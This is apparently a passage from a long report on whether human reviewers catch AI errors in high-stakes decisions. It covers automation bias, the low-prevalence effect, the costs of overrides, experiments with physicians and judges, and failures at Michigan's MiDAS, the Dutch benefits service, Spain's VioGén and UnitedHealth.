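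The third reviewer is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. For 100 disputed claims at $10 a review, the agency would pay for 232 reviews instead of 100. It would spend another $1,320 to get 9.6 more decisions right, or about $138 each. That is worthwhile if a wrong decision does $500 of harm.

A majority vote helps only if each reviewer is right more often than not. If a claim misleads most people and each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of getting it right, the majority will be right only 35% of the time. The cleaner's claim may be one of these, because three reviewers who all rely on the same outdated tax record will probably all uphold the refusal.

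Seeing the same AI output can also lead reviewers to make the same mistakes. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and all three reviewers adopt its answer in 60% of cases. In the other 40%, they decide independently, as before.

| | Reviewers decide independently | Reviewers adopt the AI's answer in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer is right | 80% | 80% |
| All three agree | 52% | 81% |
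| The majority is right | 90% | 84% |

The reviewers agree far more often, but none has become more accurate, and most of the benefit of having three people is lost. A manager who looked only at agreement would think the AI had improved the team.

To keep judgements independent, the agency can hide the AI's answer until each reviewer has recorded a decision. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this method when people labelled text, and an expert then settled the disagreements. At that stage, the AI helped by finding some examples that people had overlooked.

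Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested an arrangement that needs fewer human reviewers because the AI acts as one of the first two. A person and the AI decide separately, and a second person breaks any tie. Using 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, they calculated how this would have compared with showing the AI's advice to one person. Deciding separately was more accurate in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall, and required a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases.

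The gain came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI correctly disagreed with the first person, tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time, while people who received the same kind of advice accepted it 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, tie-breakers rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so tie-breaking was more accurate on average. But an agency that employs reviewers mainly to stop the AI's worst mistakes might reasonably prefer to have the AI advise them, even though that method is less accurate overall.

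The benefit also depends on how accurate the AI is. If reviewers are right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, this method beats the AI alone only if the AI is right less than about 94% of the time. The agency's AI is right on 95% of all claims, so using the method on every claim would slightly reduce accuracy. On the 200 least certain claims, where the AI is right 82.5% of the time, it would raise accuracy to about 90%.

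Using another AI instead of a second human reviewer may add less independence than it seems to. In Kim and colleagues' study, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms of a paper, compared with 3% for pairs of people.

### Does AI make reviewers consistent?

AI assistance often increases agreement among reviewers, sometimes because it makes them more accurate. In *iSight*, pathologists first judged images alone and could then change their answers after seeing the AI's prediction. On one set of images, their average kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.70, and their accuracy improved too. On a second set, kappa rose from 0.74 to 0.76, but there were no reference answers, so the pathologists may have corrected mistakes or made the same new ones.

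Schroeder and colleagues found a much larger effect in an experiment with 410 online workers. Groups of five labelled the themes in quotations about vaccines and community life, with or without suggestions from an AI model. All five people chose 8% of the labels GPT-4 had picked when they worked without suggestions, and 38% when the form already had GPT-4's labels highlighted.

The workers didn't finish faster with the suggestions, but they felt more confident. A majority found four quotations in which someone based a vaccine decision on data when they worked without AI, and 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. An agency that saw only the AI-assisted answers would have no sign that anything was wrong. The labels were subjective and the workers weren't experts, so trained reviewers may resist suggestions better.

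The same problem can make an AI look more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, when compared with the labels of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 when compared with the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. An agency would make this mistake if it tested its AI by treating its reviewers' final decisions as the right answers.

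To find out why agreement has risen, the agency should record reviewers' decisions before and after they see the AI's output, and look separately at cases where the AI is wrong. More agreement on the right answer in those cases would be a useful gain in consistency, but more agreement on the AI's wrong answer would probably be due to automation bias.

### When consistency isn't the goal

A perfectly consistent team can still be wrong. Kahneman and colleagues compare noise to a bathroom scale that gives a different weight each time you step on it, and bias to one that always reads four pounds too low. Suppose the cleaner should get $600 a month. If one reviewer awards $500 and another awards $700, each is off by $100. If both award $450, they agree, but each is off by $150.

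Shared mistakes are also harder to notice because reviewers don't disagree about them. If every reviewer trusted the tax records, everyone whose former employer reported late would lose their benefit, but the agency's kappa would still be high.

The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* quotes Kahneman's definition of noise as "the variability where you don't want it". He thought that diversity of opinion was valuable in many situations, but that courts and insurers should be consistent. A benefits agency should likewise be consistent when two claimants are in the same position, although a rule may treat claimants' positions as the same when they differ.

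In a reply to *Refugee Roulette*, the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky accepted that the disparities in judges' grant rates were dramatic but warned against drastic responses and argued that some inconsistency has to be tolerated, according to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. A quota would bring the rates together, but a judge who had reached it might have to refuse someone who faced persecution.

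Discretion also carries a risk. Evidence from Kentucky shows that judges used it more harshly against Black defendants than against others with the same scores. Discretion is easier to defend when reviewers have to explain how they used it. The agency could set firm criteria for everyday questions, such as which months of income count, and let reviewers depart from them if they record the fact that made the case different. If several reviewers kept recording that an employer had reported late, the agency could add late reporting to the criteria.

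## Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Nine reviewers who agree on every claim could all be missing the same errors. In experiments, people who check an AI's output catch some of its mistakes, miss many others, and change some outputs that were right. Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce.

### Why people miss errors

Suppose the AI refuses the hotel cleaner's claim, but the file contains a letter from the former employer confirming that the job has ended. One reviewer reads the letter but assumes the AI had a good reason to refuse. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A second reviewer is distracted and doesn't register what the letter says, which is an ordinary lapse of attention. A third has just checked 60 correct refusals in a row, no longer expects to find a mistake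 and closes the file early. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it can occur without AI.

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. The review's clearest evidence comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

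| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists, which would explain part of the gap. But even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong.

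A wrong output can also affect where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. The median reader's sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points, and readers looked at the lesions less often. A reviewer may therefore never see the evidence that the machine is wrong.

In laboratory searches, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Cutting the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested the effect in a hospital for *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they added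 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers during normal work, but only 12% when they read the same 100 cases in a single session.

Inattention may explain much of the low-prevalence effect, even though mammograms stay on the screen until the radiologist moves on (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, 2016). In older experiments on vigilance, people watched for brief signals, so a moment's distraction could make them miss the target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and asked after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the effect in most of the analyses. The participants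 were online volunteers doing over 1,400 dull searches, so the result may not carry over to professionals.

At the benefits agency, 5% of all claims contain an AI error, compared with 17.5% of the 200 least certain ones. Reviewers may therefore catch a larger share of the errors if they see only those 200. A better AI could lower the catch rate by making errors rarer. Suppose an upgrade cuts the AI's errors from 50 to 20 a day and the catch rate drops from 60% to 45%. Reviewers would then miss 11 errors a day instead of 20, so the upgrade would still be worth having, though it would make the reviewers less useful.

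### Errors removed and errors added

In the first worked example, reviewers removed 30 of the AI's 50 daily errors and added 19 by wrongly overturning 2% of its correct outputs. If they wrongly overturned 3%, they would add 28.5 errors, and the daily total would fall by 1.5. The agency would pay $10,000 a day for these reviews, or about $6,700 per net error removed.

If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false overturn rate, review reduces the number of errors only when:

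c × e > f × (1 − e)

The break-even false overturn rate is therefore c × e ÷ (1 − e), which for the agency is 3.2%, as in the first example. The table shows how this rate depends on which claims are reviewed, assuming a catch rate of 60% and a false overturn rate of 3% throughout.

| Claims reviewed | AI errors | Errors removed | Errors added | Net reduction | Break-even false overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
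| All 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 1.5 | 3.2% |
| 200 least certain | 35 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 12.7% |
| All 1,000, with a better AI | 10 | 6 | 29.7 | −23.7 | 0.6% |

Reviewing 200 claims produces a net reduction in errors about ten times as large as reviewing all of them, at a fifth of the cost. The last row shows that reviewers who were good enough for one system can do harm when a more accurate one replaces it.

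For yes-or-no decisions, the same condition means that more than half of all overrides must be right. In the first row, 30 of the 58.5 overrides are right, or 51%. The required share changes if some errors do more harm than others. If a wrong refusal does ten times as much harm as a wrongful payment, reversing a refusal is worthwhile when the chance that the claimant qualifies is above 9%, the same threshold as for granting overdue claims. Cancelling a grant is worthwhile only if the reviewer is more than 91% sure that the claimant doesn't qualify. The agency could therefore reasonably demand much stronger evidence for cancelling a grant than for reversing a refusal.

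### A failing AI and 48 physicians

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether reviewers notice when an AI stops working properly. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help, and told them the AI had scored 96% in testing. Its accuracy in the experiment was 90% for the first ten recordings, then fell to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The others answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

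Physicians' accuracy fell along with the AI's, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They were less accurate than the AI in the first block. In the later blocks they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than physicians working unaided. The unaided answers, which came from the group that judged first, didn't get significantly worse over the session, so harder recordings or tiredness probably don't explain the fall.

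In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians' accuracy was also their catch rate. They caught 58% of the AI's errors, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had even added a clue by pairing each sound with a picture of a different recording. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly.

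Physicians' confidence in their own first answers dropped earlier than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, though experience didn't affect the results. Participants also had no patient to examine, and a real system might fail more gradually or only for some patients.

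### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, both with and without AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. Because this is a share of those errors, it doesn't show how often clinicians followed wrong AI outputs or that the AI made them worse. If clinicians made 40 errors alone and 20 with AI, and automation bias caused 9 of those 20, its share would be 45% even though the AI had halved their errors.

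Reviewers can also reject good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. The AI assigned a high probability of severe disease to every severe case. The cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases when working alone, and the rate fell only slightly with the AI's help. Most of their mistakes involved a less obvious form of the disease, and they kept making them even when the AI indicated the right diagnosis.

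An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found both problems. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs of real applicants, and earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Some worked without AI. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

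The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. Neither removed the bias in favour of Germans. Participants chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the gap was clear, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, even though the generic AI's bias still influenced participants' choices.

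The generic AI was also more accurate, at about 91% compared with 85% for the fair one, so participants had a financial reason to follow it. In interviews, some said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An employer that wants reviewers to prevent discrimination has to tell them that this is their job, and can't reward them only for picking strong performers.

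### People, AI and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

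The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy on two different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
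| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

If an organisation is free to let the AI decide alone, the right comparison is between a person working with AI and whichever of the two does better alone. If the law requires a person to decide, as at Canada's Level III, the choice is between a person with AI and a person without it, and people usually did better with AI.

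### Judges who override risk scores

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied overrides in real decisions. Judges in a large American city decided whether to release defendants before trial, and an algorithm predicted who would miss court or be arrested for a new crime. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020 (NBER, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*).

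A lenient judge will release more people who go on to misbehave than a strict judge will, even if both are equally good at predicting misbehavior. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they estimated how many would have misbehaved if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest predicted risk.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Lenient judges released many people whom strict ones would have detained, and the researchers used how those people behaved to estimate what detained defendants would have done.

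On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, so nobody could have told them apart by counting overrides. They seem to have differed in how they used facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that somebody else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

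The study counts only misconduct as an error, so a judge who released a defendant because of a sick child at home would look like a poor predictor. But the law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar across several definitions of misconduct.

### Does newer AI change the results?

Most of these experiments used older or simulated AI. The judges' algorithm was in use before 2020, and the Joint Research Centre trained small statistical models in 2023. Even the study Schlicker and colleagues published in November 2026 used data collected by May 2024. The age of the technology matters less when researchers plant the errors, because those experiments test how people respond to a wrong answer. But today's systems make fewer mistakes and can generate fluent justifications for them, which could make the mistakes harder to catch.

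In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their comparison for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

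Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined an earlier experiment in which people talking to a language model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues think some of the success may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and this advantage shrinks as models improve.

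### Do the usual remedies work?

Explanations, which are meant to help reviewers see where the AI went wrong, made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In an experiment described in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians using a deliberately biased AI were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. In the 2026 analysis, by contrast, people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations. But that result compares different experiments and measures overall performance. Explanations could raise the average by persuading people to accept right answers, without helping them reject wrong ones.

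Showing arguments for both possible answers may work better than explaining only the AI's choice. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people hard questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them it was usually but not always right. People who first read the model's arguments for each answer did better when the model was wrong but no better overall, so the method may suit an agency that cares most about catching errors.

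Confidence scores also made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Reviewers can't use them to spot errors that the AI makes with high confidence. And if the agency already selects the 200 claims with the lowest scores for review, reviewers learn little from seeing a low score beside each one.

A general warning probably isn't enough either. The Joint Research Centre told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but they still followed it as much as they followed the fair AI. Participants later asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An instruction such as "check whether the job has ended before you uphold a refusal based on income" would help a benefits reviewer more than "be alert to bias".

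There is little evidence on whether training prevents automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested 44 physicians who, according to the health-care newsletter AI-Rx, had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors. The physicians diagnosed six cases, and half received ChatGPT suggestions with errors planted in three of them. AI-Rx reports that the physicians still anchored on the AI's recommendations and concludes that training doesn't prevent automation bias. Because all 44 had the training, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

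Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missing rare targets, including making people slow down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), the only one that helped was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms. If the agency used bursts of seeded cases to raise the catch rate from 60% to 70%, reviewers would remove 5 more errors a day from the 1,000 claims. If this also raised the false overturn rate from 2% to 2.6%, they would introduce nearly 6 more errors a day.

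Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's output is the most intuitive approach, and studies of it conflict. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. But in the heart sound experiment, judging first didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last block, physicians who judged first caught 52% of the AI's errors, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first. The physicians who judged first gave better initial answers than final ones, so they were giving up correct judgements after seeing the AI's.

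Having reviewers judge first could therefore work better if they can't simply switch to the AI's answer. When the reviewer and the AI disagree, the agency can send the claim to a second person, as in the tie-breaking method that Berger and colleagues tested.

The recorded first answers could also expose a failing AI. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no claims, and make their mistakes independently of the AI's. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they would disagree with it on 23% of claims. If its accuracy fell to 60%, they would disagree on 44%. A manager could see the increase in the log even if individual reviewers, like most of the physicians, didn't notice that the AI had got worse.

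### When a reviewer adds something

Review is most likely to help when the reviewer has information the machine lacks. The better judges seem to have used such information well, and a benefits reviewer can get it by phoning an employer. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study in which AI predictions didn't make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information. But extra information isn't enough, because the weaker judges had it too and used it badly. A fact helps if it bears directly on the question, like the date the cleaner's job ended, but an impression that the cleaner sounded evasive on the phone probably doesn't help.

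Review can also help when an answer is easier to check than to produce. If the AI searches a 60-page file and reports an income of 900 from the payslip on page 41, a reviewer can check that page in a few seconds. But if it predicts that a claimant will commit fraud next year, the reviewer can't look up the answer and can only make a competing prediction.

An answer can be hard to check even when people can look things up. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people research GPT-4's answers online, and the participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who doesn't know the subject may find pages that seem to support a wrong answer and take them as confirmation.

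An agency can improve the conditions for review by dividing the work. The AI could calculate the benefit and identify the income figure it used, and the reviewer could check whether that figure is still correct. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although few experiments in the earlier analysis had tested a fixed split. In the cleaner's case, the reviewer would start by asking whether the cleaner still has the second job, which one phone call can answer, rather than whether the AI was right to refuse.

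## Where has human review of high-stakes systems failed?

Experiments show that reviewers miss errors. Official reviews and outside investigations have documented serious harm where governments relied on such reviewers in Michigan, the Netherlands and Spain. In a fourth case, patients accuse the American insurer UnitedHealth of letting software do a doctor's job, but no court has yet decided whether they are right.

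### Michigan's fraud accusations

MiDAS, the fraud system at Michigan's unemployment agency, checked claimants' reported earnings against employers' records. According to Government Technology, it ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and decided cases going back to 2007. The penalty for fraud could be four times the disputed sum.

Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while the employer reported what she had earned in each week. If she earned $100 one week and $200 the next, she would have reported $150 for each. A clerk could have seen that the totals matched, but MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to win her case.

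The agency later re-examined two groups of fraud findings:

| Who made the finding | Findings re-examined | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and The Guardian reported the result for the automated cases. The lower rate comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It is an interim figure from when the agency had re-examined about half of the 28,000 findings that involved staff, and it is close to the 44% that Crootof and colleagues cite.

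The table covers only the accusations that staff let stand, so it doesn't show that staff halved the error rate. If MiDAS had wrongly flagged 930 of 1,000 cases and staff had kept all 70 correct accusations, staff would have had to catch 93% of the errors, letting through only 63, to bring the error rate among the remaining findings down to 47.5%. Few reviewers catch that many errors, so the cases that reached staff were probably more accurate before review. Calculating the real catch rate would require knowing how many flagged cases staff dropped.

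In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally relied on averaged quarterly wages. Averaging can assign earnings to weeks when a person earned nothing. Someone who earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits, has an average of $600 a week and so appears to have been working while claiming. A reviewer who saw only the average would make the same mistake as the computer. Staff needed week-by-week pay records, or time to ask the employer for them.

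The agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015, and a court settlement later made the change binding, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The University of Michigan's STPP (2024), a technology policy programme, estimates that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. Those who sued waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

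### The Dutch benefits scandal

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits service used a risk model to choose which claims for childcare and rent benefits its staff should check. The model was trained on past correct and incorrect applications. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found that the model scored each application from 0 to 1 using a few dozen indicators, including the distance between the family's home and the nursery and whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that low-scoring childcare applications went through automatically, while staff checked those with the highest scores.

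In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Azarkan (DENK) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2022), a record of parliamentary questions, the government replied that staff, not the model, always decided whether someone was entitled to a benefit. Staff received each case with only a citizen number and no reason for its selection, and the government said they therefore couldn't distinguish between applicants on other grounds.

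Staff didn't know what had raised an applicant's score, so they couldn't test whether it was justified and could only search the file for anything wrong. Withholding the reason could in principle keep a reviewer from adopting the model's bias, but the data protection authority found that staff could still see the applicant's nationality during the check.

Until the end of 2019, the service applied the rules so strictly that staff who found a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could stop a family's childcare benefit and reclaim past payments. Amnesty International describes parents who had to repay large sums at once, and some who lost their homes. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud checks, which gave them a reason to keep looking for faults.

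The official study *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports that the model selected nearly 93,000 applications. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. Applicants filed 3,700 objections, or about one for every 25 selected applications.

Researchers also compared files the model selected with files from other checks. For childcare, these came from a check on families with large benefits.

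| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the sample | 600 | 600 |
| Staff phoned the family or someone else | 96 | 77 |
| Family did not fully answer a letter | 221 | 197 |
| Staff then sent a reminder | 71 | 14 |
| Family objected or asked for a revision | 67 | 81 |
| Family won | 46 | 51 |

By law, staff had to send a reminder and wait for its deadline to pass before stopping a benefit over a missing reply. They sent one in only 32% of the unanswered cases that the model had selected, and in 7% of the others. Families who objected usually won. The researchers chose the sample to include a mix of outcomes, so these shares don't apply to all 93,000 applications.

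The study found no sign that staff treated people the model had selected more harshly than others. This is limited reassurance, because both groups faced the same strict rules and the researchers didn't judge whether individual decisions were right. But it does correct a common account that an algorithm caused the whole scandal. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, about 5,500 were later officially recognised as victims. The government had already compensated 19,000 parents by mid-2021, so most victims must have come under suspicion in other ways.

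Even careful checks could not have made the selection fair. Suppose 10% of applications contain a small mistake, whatever the applicant's nationality, and staff check half of the applications from foreigners but only 5% of those from Dutch citizens. If staff find every mistake and never invent one, 5% of the foreigners lose money, compared with 0.5% of the Dutch citizens. A reviewer looking at a single file can't see this difference, so someone also has to compare the people the model selects with those it doesn't.

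The service shut down the model in July 2020, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Regulators are still dealing with similar tools. In its *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the data protection authority urged the tax administration to plan how to check whether its selection tools comply with Article 22 of the GDPR. The administration sent a plan that December, and the authority responded in its *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026).

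### Spain's domestic violence scores

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. The software adds up weighted answers to a questionnaire to assign a risk level, which determines how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low. An outside audit by Eticas, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, found that officers kept the software's level in 95% of cases.

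That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, so the outcomes matter more. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that VioGén had 92,000 active cases, 83% of them at the lower risk levels. About 8% of women rated "negligible" risk and 14% of those rated "low" risk reported further harm. Since 2007, partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women after an assessment. In a sample of 98 women killed between 2010 and 2022, VioGén had rated 55 as negligible or low risk, according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law.

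These figures suggest that the scores have some predictive value. If 83% of women have the lower ratings but account for only 56% of the killings, women with higher ratings are killed about four times as often. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and the women with higher ratings also got more protection. The lower-rated group accounts for most of the deaths because it is so large.

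Those deaths are too rare for an officer to learn easily from them which low scores to distrust. The 247 killings amount to about 15 a year. Perhaps 8 of those involve women with lower ratings, out of some 76,000 such women. An officer who handled 200 of their cases a year would see such a killing about once in 48 years. Repeat violence is much more common. Among 200 women, 16 to 28 would report further harm, so police forces could use those reports to teach officers what the questionnaire misses.

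AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few officers had training in gender-based violence and that some relied blindly on the software. Eticas found that only 35% of the women knew their score, which made it hard for the rest to correct a wrong one.

Reviewers can sometimes help by asking what to do next. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who had wanted to change her locks. Three weeks later, her former partner allegedly entered her home with his key, and she died in a fire there. An officer who learned that he still had a key could have helped her change the locks, even if her risk score stayed the same.

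There is also a serious case for keeping VioGén. The Star reports that it has reduced repeat attacks overall, and AlgorithmWatch found that hardly anyone thinks women would be safer without it. The evidence that review failed is weaker here than in Michigan, because nobody has published how often officers were right to raise a score, or how many deaths they would have prevented by raising scores more often.

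### UnitedHealth's nursing care estimates

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care for patients who have left hospital. Its tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much therapy they will need and where they are likely to go afterwards. Patients with Medicare Advantage plans sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used these estimates instead of doctors' judgement to end their coverage. They also allege that managers disciplined employees who departed from the estimates.

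UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool decides coverage. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who can approve care but can't refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors. The company says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on the tool.

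If that is accurate, doctors make every refusal, as California's SB 1120 requires of insurers it covers. The tool could still affect who gets refused, because coordinators use it to help decide when to review a patient's stay. If it predicts 14 days, a coordinator might schedule a review on day 12 rather than day 20. The doctor who then refuses further care may never have seen the estimate, even though it led to the review happening eight days earlier. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgement, and that Medicare requires regular assessments anyway.

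*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it started using the company naviHealth and its tool, nH Predict. Because UnitedHealth started using both together, the increase alone doesn't show which one caused it. Stricter coordinators or new instructions to doctors could also have raised the rate.

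In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the lawsuit but let the patients argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which said clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's purpose, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and the work of its internal AI review board. It must also produce records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and doctors who recommend care. These could show whether the patients are right that staff were not free to disagree with the tool's estimates.

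The same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved back the deadlines for deciding whether the patients can represent a wider group. In August, the two sides were arguing over UnitedHealth's late request to add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). The main accusation remains unproven, as in the case against Cigna.

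### Green's argument against oversight rules

Lawmakers often respond to such cases by requiring more human oversight. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this is a mistake. Of the 41 policies the paper surveys, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, and the rest either stress that staff can use their own discretion or call for "meaningful" oversight.

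Green first objects that people can't reliably do what these policies require. The paper cites laboratory evidence of automation bias, as well as police in London who judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain people the tool recommended releasing.

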